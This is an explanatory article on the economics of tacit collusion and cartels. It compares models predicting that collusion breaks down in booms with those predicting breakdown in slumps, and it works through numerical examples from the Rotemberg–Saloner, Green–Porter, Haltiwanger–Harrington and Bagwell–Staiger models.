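# Whether collusion breaks down in booms or in slumps

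## How rivals keep to an agreement, and why demand matters

Collusion is an arrangement in which rival firms hold their prices above the competitive level, or their output below it. Some firms collude by explicit agreement, which makes them a cartel. Others rely on an unspoken understanding, which economists call tacit collusion. Both are hard to sustain because each firm could earn more in the short run by quietly undercutting the rest, and competition law usually bans such agreements, so no court will enforce them. Whether collusion lasts depends partly on demand, and economists have long disagreed about whether it is more likely to break down in a boom, when a firm can gain the most by undercutting, or in a slump, when every firm is short of business.

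### Why anyone keeps the agreement

The standard explanation treats competition as a repeated game, in which the same firms set prices period after period and can react to what the others did before. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work through the simplest case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Two firms make an identical product at the same constant unit cost, and buyers choose whichever is cheaper. If the firms met only once, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost and neither made a profit. If they meet repeatedly, both can charge a high price and split the profit, on the understanding that any undercutting will return them permanently to pricing at cost.

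Suppose the high price yields a profit of 100 per period, or 50 for each of two firms. A firm that slightly undercuts this price takes the whole market and earns almost 100 that period, so it gains almost 50 by cheating. Its punishment is to earn nothing, instead of 50, in every later period. The present value of that loss depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit received next period. At δ = 0.6, earning 50 in every period from the next one on is worth 75 today, which is more than the gain from cheating, so the firm keeps its price up. At δ = 0.4, those profits are worth only about 33 today, so the firm cheats.

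The general rule is the incentive constraint: the gain from cheating must not exceed the discounted future profit lost through punishment. If G is the gain and L is the loss in each later period, then

G ≤ δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL / (1 − δ)

If two equal firms split a constant profit π, G and L both equal π/2 and cancel, which leaves 1 ≤ δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

A threshold of one half is easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, and firms that can change their prices every month are far more patient than that. The threshold is higher when there are more firms, because each has a smaller share of the market and so has more to take from the others by cheating and less to lose later. With n equal firms it is 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three firms and nine tenths for ten. Slow reactions also raise the threshold. If two firms can change their prices only every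 fourth period, a cheat gets four periods of extra sales before the other can respond, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.84.

The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Pricing at cost meets this condition, because a firm whose rival prices at cost can do no better by charging anything else. Firms can sometimes punish each other more harshly. In the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with the ships of one targeted rival. Harsher threats can support higher prices, but carrying them out loses the punishers money in the short run, so they need a longer-term reason to do it. None of this guarantees that firms will collude. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) point out in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* that pricing at cost in every period is also always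 a possible outcome.

The size of the profit, π, dropped out of the calculation, so collusion is exactly as easy to sustain in a market that is permanently twice as large. Demand matters when current demand differs from expected future demand, because current demand determines the gain from cheating and future demand determines the loss. A boom that firms expect to pass raises the gain without changing the loss, which is the core of Rotemberg and Saloner's argument that collusion is harder to sustain in booms.

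### The older view: slumps cause price wars

That argument went against what most specialists believed. F. M. Scherer stated the common view in his 1980 textbook, *Industrial Market Structure and Economic Performance*, writing that when business turns sour, "price cutting runs most rampant among oligopolists with high fixed costs". (Oligopolists are sellers in a market with only a few sellers.) Rotemberg and Saloner quoted this line and called it the folklore of their field. They conceded that one could build a model in which recessions set off price wars, but rejected the folklore on empirical grounds.

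Aiginger, Mueller and Weiss (1998), in *Objectives, topics and methods in industrial organization during the nineties*, surveyed 114 experts on how markets work and thought the sample represented European specialists fairly well. According to Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, who give the number as 113, most of the experts still believed the folklore that price wars are more likely when demand is low. The survey shows only what experts believed, not when price wars happen.

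The older view starts from idle capacity. A steelworks or a cement plant costs much the same to own whether it runs at full or half capacity, and one more tonne costs little to make. In an article for a business school, Brian Viard writes that a firm in a slump has heavy fixed costs spread over very few units, so it cuts its price to win sales and lower its average cost. Its competitors have the same costs and cut their prices too. They all end up with lower prices and roughly the market shares they started with.

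This argument is incomplete. A firm pays its fixed costs whether it cheats or not, so they don't change the temptation to cheat for a firm that values every dollar of profit equally. (They could matter by threatening it with bankruptcy, but that is a different argument.) Bernhardt and Rastad find that high fixed costs and risk aversion together can make it harder to keep to an agreement in slumps, though neither is enough alone. They study countries that collude by restricting output, such as the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. These countries are risk-averse in the sense that they value an extra dollar more when they are poor.

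An example that fits their model shows why. In a slump, each of two members earns 16 before fixed costs by keeping the agreement and 18 by cheating. In a boom, the figures are 64 and 72. Cheating therefore gains 2 in money in the slump and 8 in the boom, and a fixed cost of 14 changes neither gain. If each member instead values its profit at the cube root of the amount, the boom is still more tempting without fixed costs (0.16 against 0.10). With the fixed cost of 14, cheating doubles profit in the slump, from 2 to 4, but only raises it from 50 to 58 in the boom. The temptation is then 0.33 in the slump and 0.19 in the boom. In a still larger boom it rises again because the gain in money is so large, so for moderate degrees of risk aversion Bernhardt and Rastad find that collusion is easiest when demand is intermediate. Scherer's sentence can therefore hold, but only for sellers who are close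 to desperate, and high fixed costs alone don't make a firm desperate.

### Price wars in which nobody cheats

The repeated game described so far has an awkward feature. If the threat works, nobody cheats, so nobody is ever punished and no price war ever happens. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, traced this to the assumption that firms can see what their rivals do. In their model a firm knows its own output and the market price, and nothing else. The price depends on total output and also on a random shock to demand that no firm observes. A low price might mean that someone has secretly produced too much, or it might mean that buyers have stayed away. The arrangement that copes with this works as follows:

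1. The firms settle on a restricted output for each, a trigger price, and a length of time for punishment.
2. As long as the market price stays at or above the trigger, everyone keeps to the restricted output.
3. When the price drops below the trigger, for whatever reason, every firm goes back to the larger output it would choose if there were no agreement.
4. They stay there for the fixed time, whatever prices do meanwhile, and then return to the restricted output.

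A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger level. The terms of the agreement balance these two effects exactly, so no firm overproduces. Weak demand still pushes the price below that level occasionally.

Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat and that the low price therefore came from weak demand. They still punish each other, because if they let a low price pass, firms could overproduce without risk the next time and the agreement would break down. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices and a 2.5% chance each week of hitting the trigger. This produces about one ten-week price war a year, close to what Porter had estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

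In Jean Tirole's version of the model, which Ivaldi and colleagues set out, firms cheat by secretly cutting prices rather than by secretly raising output. Each of two firms sees only its own price and sales, and with some probability demand vanishes for a period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it or demand has vanished, so it starts a price war of fixed length in either case. The war has to last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but no longer, because the firms will also have to go through it when neither has cheated. Applying Ivaldi and colleagues' condition with a discount factor of 0.9, the war must last two periods if the probability that demand vanishes is 10%, and eight if it is 40%. Above about 44%, no war is long enough to deter cheating.

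In Green and Porter's model, a price war starts when demand drops and firms neither expected nor saw the drop. The model is often taken as support for the older view, but it links price wars only to this kind of weak demand. Firms can allow for a widely known recession when they judge whether a price is suspiciously low, and Green and Porter mention correcting prices for the predictable part of demand.

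In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars sustain the cartel. The model therefore also contradicts the argument that competition authorities can ignore an industry with such wars because its cartels keep collapsing by themselves.

### What falls, and when

A price war is a sharp fall in price among colluding firms, but the fall alone does not show what caused it. The question of whether collusion breaks down in slumps can mean whether prices fall, whether markups (the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit) fall, or whether the agreement ends, and the answers may differ.

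Prices can fall even when firms collude perfectly. Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q each, and production costs nothing. The most profitable price for a cartel is 50. If demand weakens so that buyers will take Q units only at a price of 80 − Q each, the most profitable price falls to 40, and a cartel that colludes as fully as before will cut its price by a fifth.

Markups are a better measure, but they are hard to observe. The usual substitute is sales minus payroll and materials, divided by sales, but Rotemberg and Saloner point out that part of the payroll is a fixed cost. A firm that sells at 10, spends 6 on each extra unit and pays 200 in salaries regardless of output would have a measured margin of 20% at 100 units and 30% at 200 units, although its true markup is the same. In *The Business Cycle And Competition In The U.S. Brewing Industry*, Gallet and Euzent describe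 another problem with comparing margins with sales, which is that sales may be high either because demand has risen or because firms have cut their prices.

When firms choose output instead of price, even a perfectly measured markup can mislead about collusion. In the Bernhardt and Rastad model, with two sellers and no cost per unit, full collusion gives a price of 30 when the demand curve starts at 60. If that starting point doubles to 120 and collusion ends entirely, the price is 40, so the markup is a third higher even though the firms no longer collude. Bernhardt and Rastad therefore measure collusion by how far output exceeds the monopoly level.

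A price war may mean that the members have abandoned their agreement for good, or that they have suspended it for a period fixed in advance, as in Green and Porter. It may also mean that they have moved together to a lower price that none of them is tempted to undercut, which is what Rotemberg and Saloner expect in booms. In that last case they are still colluding, so the agreement hasn't broken down, even if a chart of prices looks the same.

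"Boom" and "slump" need similar care, because each can refer to the level of demand or to its direction. Suppose demand runs 80, 100, 120, 100 and then repeats. It stands at 100 twice in each cycle, once while rising and once while falling. The gain from cheating is the same both times, but a firm that cheats while demand is rising has more profit to lose in the months ahead. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, uses a comparison of this kind to separate the level of demand from its direction. Expectations also matter, because demand that has risen for two years may be about to collapse, and firms that know this will put little value on the future of their agreement.

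Rotemberg and Saloner assume independent demand shocks, meaning that today's demand doesn't help predict later demand. They define a boom as a high level of demand. Because firms in their model always expect average demand in the future, during a boom they expect demand to fall, as Fabra notes. Other authors use "boom" for a period in which demand is still rising. The surveyed experts' answer concerned low demand, which is a level. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, concluded that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, by which they meant periods of falling demand, when a price war sacrifices relatively little future profit. They agreed that the gain from cheating is greatest in booms.

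## Rotemberg and Saloner: why a temporary boom strains collusion

Most economists know the boom argument from Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, the published version of the 1984 working paper. ("Supergame" is an older word for a repeated game.) Their model differs from the simple repeated game only in that demand goes up and down, and firms see its level before they set their prices. A firm thinking of cheating therefore knows how much business there is to take.

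### What the firms know, and when

Each period runs as follows:

1. Demand turns out high, low or somewhere in between, and every firm sees which.
2. All the firms set their prices at the same moment.
3. Buyers go to the cheapest firm. Firms that charge the same price share the sales equally.
4. Every firm learns what the others charged, and the next period begins.

Demand shocks are independent across periods. The rest of the model is the same as in the simple repeated game, including the punishment. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, all firms price at cost forever.

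Rotemberg and Saloner assume that punishment lasts for ever because their firms see both demand and prices. The firms never have to carry out a threat that works, so they lose nothing by making it as harsh as possible. Green and Porter's firms had to keep their price wars short because weak demand could set one off. Rotemberg and Saloner admit that an endless punishment is less convincing in an industry whose members change over time, and they allow for this by using lower discount factors in their numerical examples.

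A firm has more to gain by cheating in a boom than in a slump, but it has the same amount to lose, because later demand does not depend on today's demand.

### How high demand can go before the monopoly price fails

The best the firms can do together is to charge the monopoly price, meaning the price a single seller would choose. Let π(a) be the profit each of N firms earns at that price when demand is at level a. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market and earns almost N times as much, so its gain from cheating is (N − 1)π(a). Let K be the value today of all the later profit it would lose. The monopoly price holds as long as

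(N − 1)π(a) ≤ K

The left side rises with demand, while the right side stays constant. If demand varies enough, the two sides are equal at a cut-off level, a*. Above a*, the firms cannot hold the monopoly price, but they can still collude as long as no firm's profit exceeds K/(N − 1), the level at which the gain from cheating is exactly K.

K itself depends on the cut-off, since part of what a cheat would lose is its profit in future booms, and the firms will have to hold that profit down too:

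K = δ/(1 − δ) × the expected value of the smaller of π(a) and π(a*)

Both conditions must therefore hold at once. If several cut-offs satisfy them, Rotemberg and Saloner pick the highest, which is best for the firms. A cut-off exists within the range of demand if δ is above 1 − 1/N, so that the firms are patient enough to collude at all, and if profits in the largest boom are far enough above the average. If the firms are that patient but boom profits are not high enough, they can charge the monopoly price all the time.

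### Two firms and two levels of demand

Suppose two firms with no production costs can sell a total of Q units at a price of a − Q each. Every period is equally likely to be a slump, where a is 16, or a boom, where a is 24. The monopoly price is half of a, so it is 8 in a slump and 12 in a boom. If the firms charge it and split the profit equally, each earns 32 of the total 64 in a slump and 72 of the total 144 in a boom.

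With two firms, the gain from cheating equals what each firm already earns, so it is 32 in the slump and 72 in the boom. The loss is an average of 52 in every later period. The boom is the harder test, and the monopoly price survives it if

72 ≤ 52δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 72/124 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation for the slump gives only 0.38. Nilssen's University of Oslo lecture notes, *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, give the general threshold for two firms and two equally likely states as 2/(3 + s/b), where s is slump profit and b is boom profit. Since s/b lies between 0 and 1, the threshold lies between one half and two thirds, however large the boom is.

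Now let the discount factor be 0.55. An average loss of 52 per period is worth 63.6 today, which is less than 72, so the monopoly price fails in the boom. It is tempting to conclude that each firm can earn 63.6 in booms instead. But if booms bring only 63.6, the future is worth less than the firms had assumed, and the threat supports only 58.4. That lowers the value of the future again, and so on. The process settles where boom profit per firm, x, equals the loss that it helps to create:

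x = (0.55/0.45) × (32 + x)/2, which gives x ≈ 50.3

The firms together must therefore earn about 100.6 in the boom instead of 144. A price of either 5.4 or 18.6 would give them that profit, but if both charged 18.6, either firm could cut its price to 12, take the whole market and earn 144. The boom price is therefore about 5.4, compared with 8 in the slump.

At this discount factor, K is 50.3, so the cut-off is a ≈ 20.1. The table also includes a few other levels of demand, assumed to occur too rarely to change the average.

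| Demand level a | Monopoly price | Best price the firms can hold | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 24 | 12 | 5.4 | 50.3 |
| 28 | 14 | 4.2 | 50.3 |
| 32 | 16 | 3.5 | 50.3 |

Up to the cut-off, the price rises with demand, as it would for a monopolist. Beyond it, the price falls as demand grows, because each firm's profit has to stay at 50.3 while the number of buyers goes up.

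The boom price can still be higher than the slump price. In the example, if the discount factor is 0.575, the firms have to cut the boom price from 12 to 8.8, which is above the slump price of 8. The boom price is lower than the slump price only when the discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.57. Below 0.5, the firms can't collude in either state. Ellison (2022), in the MIT course slides *Dynamic Competition*, states the general result in terms of markups, which move against demand when firms are moderately patient. In the accompanying lecture, Ellison (2022) adds that when the monopoly price rises with demand, as it does here, firms may cut the boom price and still leave it above the slump price.

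### Agreements that bend and agreements that break

In this example the price drops by about a third every time demand rises, but it stays above zero, which is what it would be without collusion. Neither firm ever cheats or is punished. The two always charge the same price as each other and split the market equally, and each earns more in the boom than in the slump.

At this point in the notes, Nilssen asks, "But is this a price war?" Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, say it isn't. They read Rotemberg and Saloner's model as one in which firms always collude, but with a degree of success that varies with demand. In a boom, the firms lower their price to keep the agreement going. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, firms stop colluding for a while. Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand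 Uncertainty*, call both kinds of event price wars, but describe a war as "mild" when all firms cut their prices together and market shares stay stable. The price cut in the example fits that description.

Bending is hard because the firms all have to work out that the right price for this particular boom is 5.4, without talking to each other if the collusion is tacit. Rotemberg and Saloner also describe a cruder arrangement, in which the firms can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. When demand is above the cut-off, every firm knows that the monopoly price can't hold. Each expects the others to price at cost, so they all do. The price collapses in the boom and recovers when demand falls back. This is an outright price war, although still not a punishment, since nobody has cheated.

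The cruder arrangement also breaks down more easily. If the discount factor is still 0.55 but booms come in only one period out of ten, the firms earn nothing in booms, and a firm that cheats would lose an average of 28.8 per period, worth 35.2 today. That is enough to deter cheating in a slump, where the gain is 32, but not in a boom, where it is 72. The price is therefore 8 in nine periods out of ten and zero in the tenth. Firms that could lower their price partway would charge about 4 in the boom and earn 40 each. If booms come half the time, as in the original example, the average loss is only 16 per period, worth 19.6 today, and the firms can't collude even in slumps. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that, in general, firms restricted in this way earn less, so they have less to lose by cheating and collude at fewer levels of demand.

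Real firms probably face both hidden and visible changes in demand. Rotemberg and Saloner considered a model with both, but found it too difficult to determine whether price wars would be more likely when everyone expected high demand. Ellison expects collusion to remain harder in booms, which could lead to lower prices, more frequent breakdowns or both, depending on the details of the model. So even if collusion is under more strain in booms, cartels don't necessarily end then.

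Athey and colleagues add the complication that firms can't observe their rivals' costs. A firm whose costs happen to be low is especially tempted to undercut, because each extra sale earns it more. If firms are not patient enough to hold a single fixed price, the best agreement may let a firm cut its price without retaliation when demand is high and its own costs are low. Prices then vary more from firm to firm in booms, and an outsider could easily mistake the permitted cuts for cheating.

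### When firms choose output, or when costs rise

So far the firms have set prices, and a cheat has been able to take the whole market. In other industries it is more realistic to assume that firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. A cheat then produces more than its share while the others' output stays the same. This lowers the price for every firm, including the cheat, so it gains much less than it would by undercutting on price. The punishment is also milder, because the firms return to the output each would choose without an agreement (the Cournot outcome) and still make some profit.

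In the same two-firm example, full collusion means that each firm produces 4 units in the slump and 6 in the boom. A firm that cheated would produce 6 units in the slump, earning 36 instead of 32, or 9 in the boom, earning 81 instead of 72. The gain from cheating is again larger in the boom, at 9 compared with 4. Without the agreement, each firm would earn 28.4 in the slump and 64 in the boom, so the punishment costs it an average of 5.8 per period. Full collusion needs a discount factor of about 0.61.

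At 0.55 the agreement has to let each firm produce slightly more in the boom, 6.24 units instead of 6. The price is then 11.5 instead of 12, still far above the slump price of 8. Rotemberg and Saloner found the same pattern in their own calculations with linear demand. The price rises with demand throughout, but beyond a certain level of demand the gap between it and the monopoly price keeps growing.

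Even the claim that booms make cheating more tempting is weaker here. It always holds if demand and marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) are straight lines, but Rotemberg and Saloner give a counterexample with a different kind of demand. To see why, suppose the two firms leave the price at 8 when the boom arrives. They now sell 8 units each instead of 4. A firm that expanded would lower the price on all 8 and could gain nothing, whereas in the slump it could gain 4. In general, the temptation to cheat falls in a boom if buyers want a fixed number of extra units at every price and the firms leave their price unchanged. In the linear example it rises only because the firms want to charge more in the boom. Where the best collusive price is the same in both states, as in the counterexample, cheating is more tempting in the slump.

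Rising marginal cost has a similar effect when firms set prices. With constant costs, a cheat will serve every buyer in the market. If each extra unit costs more than the last, it stops when one more unit would cost more than the price. Suppose four firms charge 10, and marginal cost rises steadily from zero to 10 at the sixth unit. A cheat sells 6 units and earns 30, whether buyers want 16 units in total or 20. A firm that keeps the agreement sells 4 units and earns 26.7 when total demand is 16, and sells 5 and earns 29.2 when it is 20. The gain from cheating therefore falls from 3.3 to 0.8 as demand rises.

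That calculation holds the price fixed. If the firms follow the monopoly price upward, the temptation still grows with demand, so they can follow it only up to a point. In Rotemberg and Saloner's numerical example, with five firms and 81 equally likely levels of demand, the price first rises with demand, then falls once the firms can no longer sustain the monopoly price, then rises again in the largest booms, when no single firm would want to serve the whole market. Rising costs also create a second way to cheat. If the other firms are unwilling to supply everyone at the agreed price, a firm can charge more and sell to the remaining buyers.

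A strict capacity constraint is the extreme case of rising costs, since a firm at capacity can't produce another unit at any cost. Staiger and Wolak find that when firms have such limits, low demand leads collusion to break down because it leaves them with idle capacity.

### How close to the limit the firms have to be

The strain in booms matters only for firms already close to the limit of the collusion they can sustain. A discount factor of 0.55 corresponds to an interest rate of 82% per period, and most firms are far more patient than that. Ellison complains that, with such patient firms, the basic repeated game's numerical predictions are wrong. At a discount factor of 0.99, which is reasonable for a month or less, 100 firms could collude perfectly, and economists don't think that happens. Two firms with the same discount factor could hold the monopoly price unless a boom brought more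 than 99 times the average profit.

A boom can make a difference only if something else has already brought the firms near the limit. One possibility is that firms react slowly. Ellison gives the example of fighter aircraft. If a government places an order once every 15 years, the losing firm has to wait 15 years to retaliate.

Full collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. With the demand used in the example, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.73 for three firms, 0.85 for five and 0.93 for ten. If demand never changed, the figures would be 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. A discount factor of 0.7 would let two firms charge the monopoly price in both booms and slumps. If a third firm joined them, the boom price would have to fall from 12 to about 4.6, while the slump price could stay at 8. Each additional firm narrows the range of demand over which the monopoly price holds, whereas in the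 simple repeated game adding a firm either makes no difference or ends collusion completely.

The theory therefore does not determine whether booms have a noticeable effect on any particular industry. As evidence that they do, Rotemberg and Saloner offered the price wars of the American railroads in the 1880s and the American car industry in 1955, cement prices that moved in the opposite direction to national output, and a comparison of wages, prices and employment in 20 industries.

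### If the good times are expected to last

Rotemberg and Saloner wanted to explain price wars and, more broadly, why output in many industries rises and falls together over the business cycle. In their account, an expansion begins when demand shifts towards industries with few sellers. Firms in those industries have to lower their prices to keep collusion going. This makes inputs cheaper for the industries that buy from them, so those industries produce more too.

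This led Rotemberg and Saloner to ask whether governments should try to keep demand steady. They conceded that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those later profits might well be enough to make them collude now. Steady demand could let firms collude all the time, which would leave the economy in what they called "a permanent recession".

In the two-firm example with a discount factor of 0.55, the firms can't charge 12 in a boom that may end next period. If demand stayed at 24 for ever, a firm that cheated would still gain 72 but would lose future profits worth 88 today, so the price of 12 would hold. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, relaxed the assumption of independent shocks and found that prices can still move in the opposite direction to demand, but only for certain combinations of the discount factor and the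 number of firms.

A boom with a known end falls between these cases. Suppose the firms learn that demand will stay at 24 for five periods and then go back to varying at random. In the first period, four more periods of high demand lie ahead, and the firms can charge the full 12. After that, the highest price they can sustain falls to 8.8, then 7.3, then 6.2, and finally 5.4 in the last period. Demand is the same in all five periods, but the firms have less future profit to lose as the end approaches.

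## Haltiwanger, Harrington and later models: why the outlook for demand matters

In the five-period boom, the price falls only because the outlook gets worse. Haltiwanger and Harrington built a model around this effect in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*. They replaced Rotemberg and Saloner's independent shocks with a demand cycle that every firm knows in advance, and kept the other assumptions. In each cycle, demand rises to a single peak and then falls to a trough, and the cycle repeats forever.

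With independent shocks, the gain from cheating varies with demand while the loss stays constant. In a known cycle, both vary and peak at different times.

### A cycle that everyone can foresee

The two firms from the earlier example have no costs and can sell Q units in total at a price of a − Q. Suppose a cycles through 16, 20, 24 and 20, and the discount factor is 0.62. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 32, 50, 72 and 50 in turn, and would gain the same amount by cheating.

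A firm that cheats on the way up, when a is 20, gives up 72 in the next period, then 50, 32 and 50, and then the same four amounts over and over. Their value today is

(0.62 × 72 + 0.62² × 50 + 0.62³ × 32 + 0.62⁴ × 50) / (1 − 0.62⁴) ≈ 92.6

When a is 20 again on the way down, the lost profits come in the order 32, 50, 72, 50. Their present value is only 74.6, because the lowest profit comes first. The gain from cheating is 50 in both cases.

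| Point in the cycle | a | Gain from cheating | Value today of the profits lost (δ = 0.62) | Discount factor needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 16 | 32 | 88.4 | 0.37 |
| Rising | 20 | 50 | 92.6 | 0.45 |
| Peak | 24 | 72 | 77.3 | 0.60 |
| Falling | 20 | 50 | 74.6 | 0.53 |

At a discount factor of 0.62, the firms can charge the monopoly price throughout, but only narrowly at the peak, where the gain from cheating is 72 and the resulting loss is 77.3. If the discount factor falls, the monopoly price first becomes unsustainable at the peak, at about 0.60.

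Although this may look like Rotemberg and Saloner's result, Haltiwanger and Harrington count the peak as the first period of the recession because demand falls from there on. Fabra, who restates their result, shows that in any cycle with one peak, the monopoly price first fails at the peak or later in the downswing as firms become less patient. The exact point depends on the shape of the cycle. If demand in the example ran 16, 20, 24, 23, with a small dip after the peak and then a plunge, the monopoly price would need a discount factor of 0.57 at the peak and 0.59 in the period after it, so it would first fail just before the plunge.

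Collusion is never hardest to sustain while demand is rising. Each period of rising demand has a counterpart in the following downswing, the last period in which demand is at least as high. The gain from cheating is at least as large in that later period. Demand is high between the two periods and low from the later one until the next upswing. A firm that cheats on the way up loses the high-demand profits first, while a firm that cheats on the way down loses the low-demand profits first. Firms value nearer profits more, so cheating costs them more on the way up.

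This explains why economists' summaries of the same model can seem to conflict even though, in the example, both are right. Haltiwanger and Harrington write that firms find it hardest to collude during recessions, while Bernhardt and Rastad report that, in the model, collusion is hardest at the peak of the cycle.

The result supports the folklore about slumps less than the word "recession" suggests, because Scherer and the surveyed experts had low demand in mind rather than falling demand. In the example, collusion is easiest to sustain at the trough, where a firm gains little by undercutting the others and demand is about to rise. Collusion is at risk when demand is still high but about to fall.

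### The same demand at two prices

When the firms can't sustain the monopoly price, they can again settle for the highest price that no firm wants to undercut. In the example, this gives the following prices.

| Discount factor | Trough (a = 16) | Rising (a = 20) | Peak (a = 24) | Falling (a = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.59 | 8 | 10 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
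| 0.53 | 8 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.51 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

At a discount factor of 0.53, buyers pay 10 when demand is rising and 6.9 when it is falling, even though the level of demand is the same. This is the model's most useful prediction, because Rotemberg and Saloner's firms would charge the same price both times. A researcher who compares only high demand with low demand would miss this difference.

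In the same row, the price moves against demand throughout the downswing, rising from 5.1 to 6.9 to 8 as demand falls from its peak to its trough. As demand recovers, the price first rises with it and then drops at the peak. Haltiwanger and Harrington similarly found in their simulations that prices moved against demand for a range of discount factors, more often in recessions than in booms.

The two prices differ only when the discount factor is between 0.50 and just under 0.55. More patient firms charge 10 both times, and less patient firms can't collude at all. The earlier complaint about Rotemberg and Saloner's model, that real firms are far more patient than this, applies here too. Equal prices when demand is rising and when it is falling are therefore weak evidence against collusion, since more patient firms would also charge them while colluding.

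### When high demand lingers

Demand in real markets is more predictable than Rotemberg and Saloner assumed, but it doesn't follow a fixed cycle. A good month usually makes another good month more likely. Kandori found that with shocks of this kind, prices can sometimes still move against demand.

Persistent demand helps sustain collusion in a boom, because a firm that cheats expects to lose collusive profits in more good months. This helps less than one might think, because current demand has less effect on forecasts further ahead. The forecast for ten years from now is much the same in a boom as in a slump. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, trace Kandori's result to this fading effect. Current demand fully affects the gain from cheating, but it affects the loss only through the next few periods.

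In the earlier example, demand was either 16 or 24, each equally likely whatever had happened before, and the firms needed a discount factor of 0.58 to charge the monopoly price in the boom. They need 0.56 if demand has a 70% probability of staying where it is, and 0.53 if that probability is 90%. More persistent demand therefore makes collusion in the boom easier and narrows the range of discount factors in which the firms have to cut their price. But collusion is still harder in the boom than in the slump. With 90% persistence and a discount factor of 0.51, the firms charge 8 in the slump and only 4.2 in the boom.

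Kandori's result brings the first two models closer together. If demand tends to return to its average, firms in a boom expect it to fall. Rotemberg and Saloner's model is the extreme case, in which firms expect demand to be back at its average by the next period. High demand then always coincides with an expected fall, so the model can't separate their effects on collusion. Haltiwanger and Harrington's model can, because demand in their cycle can be high and still rising.

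### Fast growth and slow growth

In *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, Bagwell and Staiger (1997) defined booms and slumps by the growth of demand instead. In their model, demand switches at random between fast-growth and slow-growth phases, and it can shrink in a slow phase.

In the simplest version, profits grow by the same factor g every period. A firm then discounts each future period by δg instead of δ, so growth has the same effect as patience. Two firms can charge the monopoly price as long as δg is at least 1/2. The size of the market doesn't matter, just as it didn't when demand was constant. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.49 can collude in a market that grows by 5% a period but not in one that doesn't grow.

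With two phases, the outcome depends on how the current phase affects the forecast. *Countercyclical Pricing in Customer Markets* (Bagwell 2004) describes the same growth process in detail. Let ρ be the probability that a boom gives way to a recession in the next period, and λ the probability that a recession gives way to a boom. A boom lasts 1/ρ periods on average and a recession 1/λ. When ρ + λ is less than 1, growth is positively correlated over time, so fast growth now makes fast growth next period more likely. When the sum is more than 1, the phases tend to alternate, and fast growth now makes fast growth next period less likely.

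Suppose the number of buyers grows by 10% a period in booms and shrinks by 10% in recessions, and each phase has a 20% chance of ending each period. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.48 to charge the monopoly price in a boom and at least 0.52 in a recession. At 0.50, they can charge it in booms, but in recessions the two firms together can earn only about 80% of the monopoly profit per buyer. If the monopoly price is 8, with the same straight-line demand as before, the recession price is about 4.4. If each phase had an 80% chance of ending instead, the firms would need a higher discount factor in booms (0.51) than in recessions (0.49).

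Bagwell and Staiger's general result follows the same pattern. The highest prices that firms can sustain are at least as high in booms as in recessions if growth is positively correlated, and at most as high if it is negatively correlated. The price difference is greater when booms are short and when recessions are long. This makes sense when the correlation is positive, because a firm in a recession refrains from cheating mainly to profit from the next boom, which is worth less if it is far off or short.

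Bagwell cites estimates by the economist James Hamilton that growth in American national output is positively correlated over time. If an industry's own demand behaves like the whole economy, its collusive prices should be higher in booms.

In *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, Bagwell and Staiger also incorporated Rotemberg and Saloner's argument by adding temporary demand shocks within each phase. A sudden large order during a boom raises the gain from cheating without changing expected growth, so firms may have to lower their price until it has passed. On this reading, the two older models describe different timescales. Firms may cut prices in a busy month and still charge more, on average, during a long expansion than during a long contraction.

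### If output is expected to keep rising

Macroeconomists long assumed that collusion makes markups countercyclical, meaning that they fall in booms. Afrouzi (2016), in *Endogenous Firm Competition and the Cyclicality of Markups*, argues that this result came from an assumption about output rather than from collusion itself. In standard business cycle models, a favourable shock raises output at once and output then returns to normal, so every boom is a period when output is expected to fall.

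Afrouzi first simplifies the problem to two periods. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and a firm that cheats faces one period of ordinary competition before collusion resumes. Each firm therefore compares its gain from cheating at today's demand, A₁, with its loss at tomorrow's demand, A₂. Only the ratio A₂/A₁ matters, so if both rise by 10%, the markup the firms can sustain stays the same. If today's demand rises by 10% and tomorrow's by 20%, they can sustain a higher markup, even though business is already better than usual. In the full model, the markup depends on the present value of all expected changes in output.

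After many kinds of shock, measured output often follows a hump shape, rising for some time before it falls back, rather than jumping and then declining. When Afrouzi calibrated a model of tacit collusion to American data and included the hump, markups rose with output during the upward part but peaked before output did. Nekarda and Ramey had found this timing in American data, and the version of the model without the hump failed to reproduce it.

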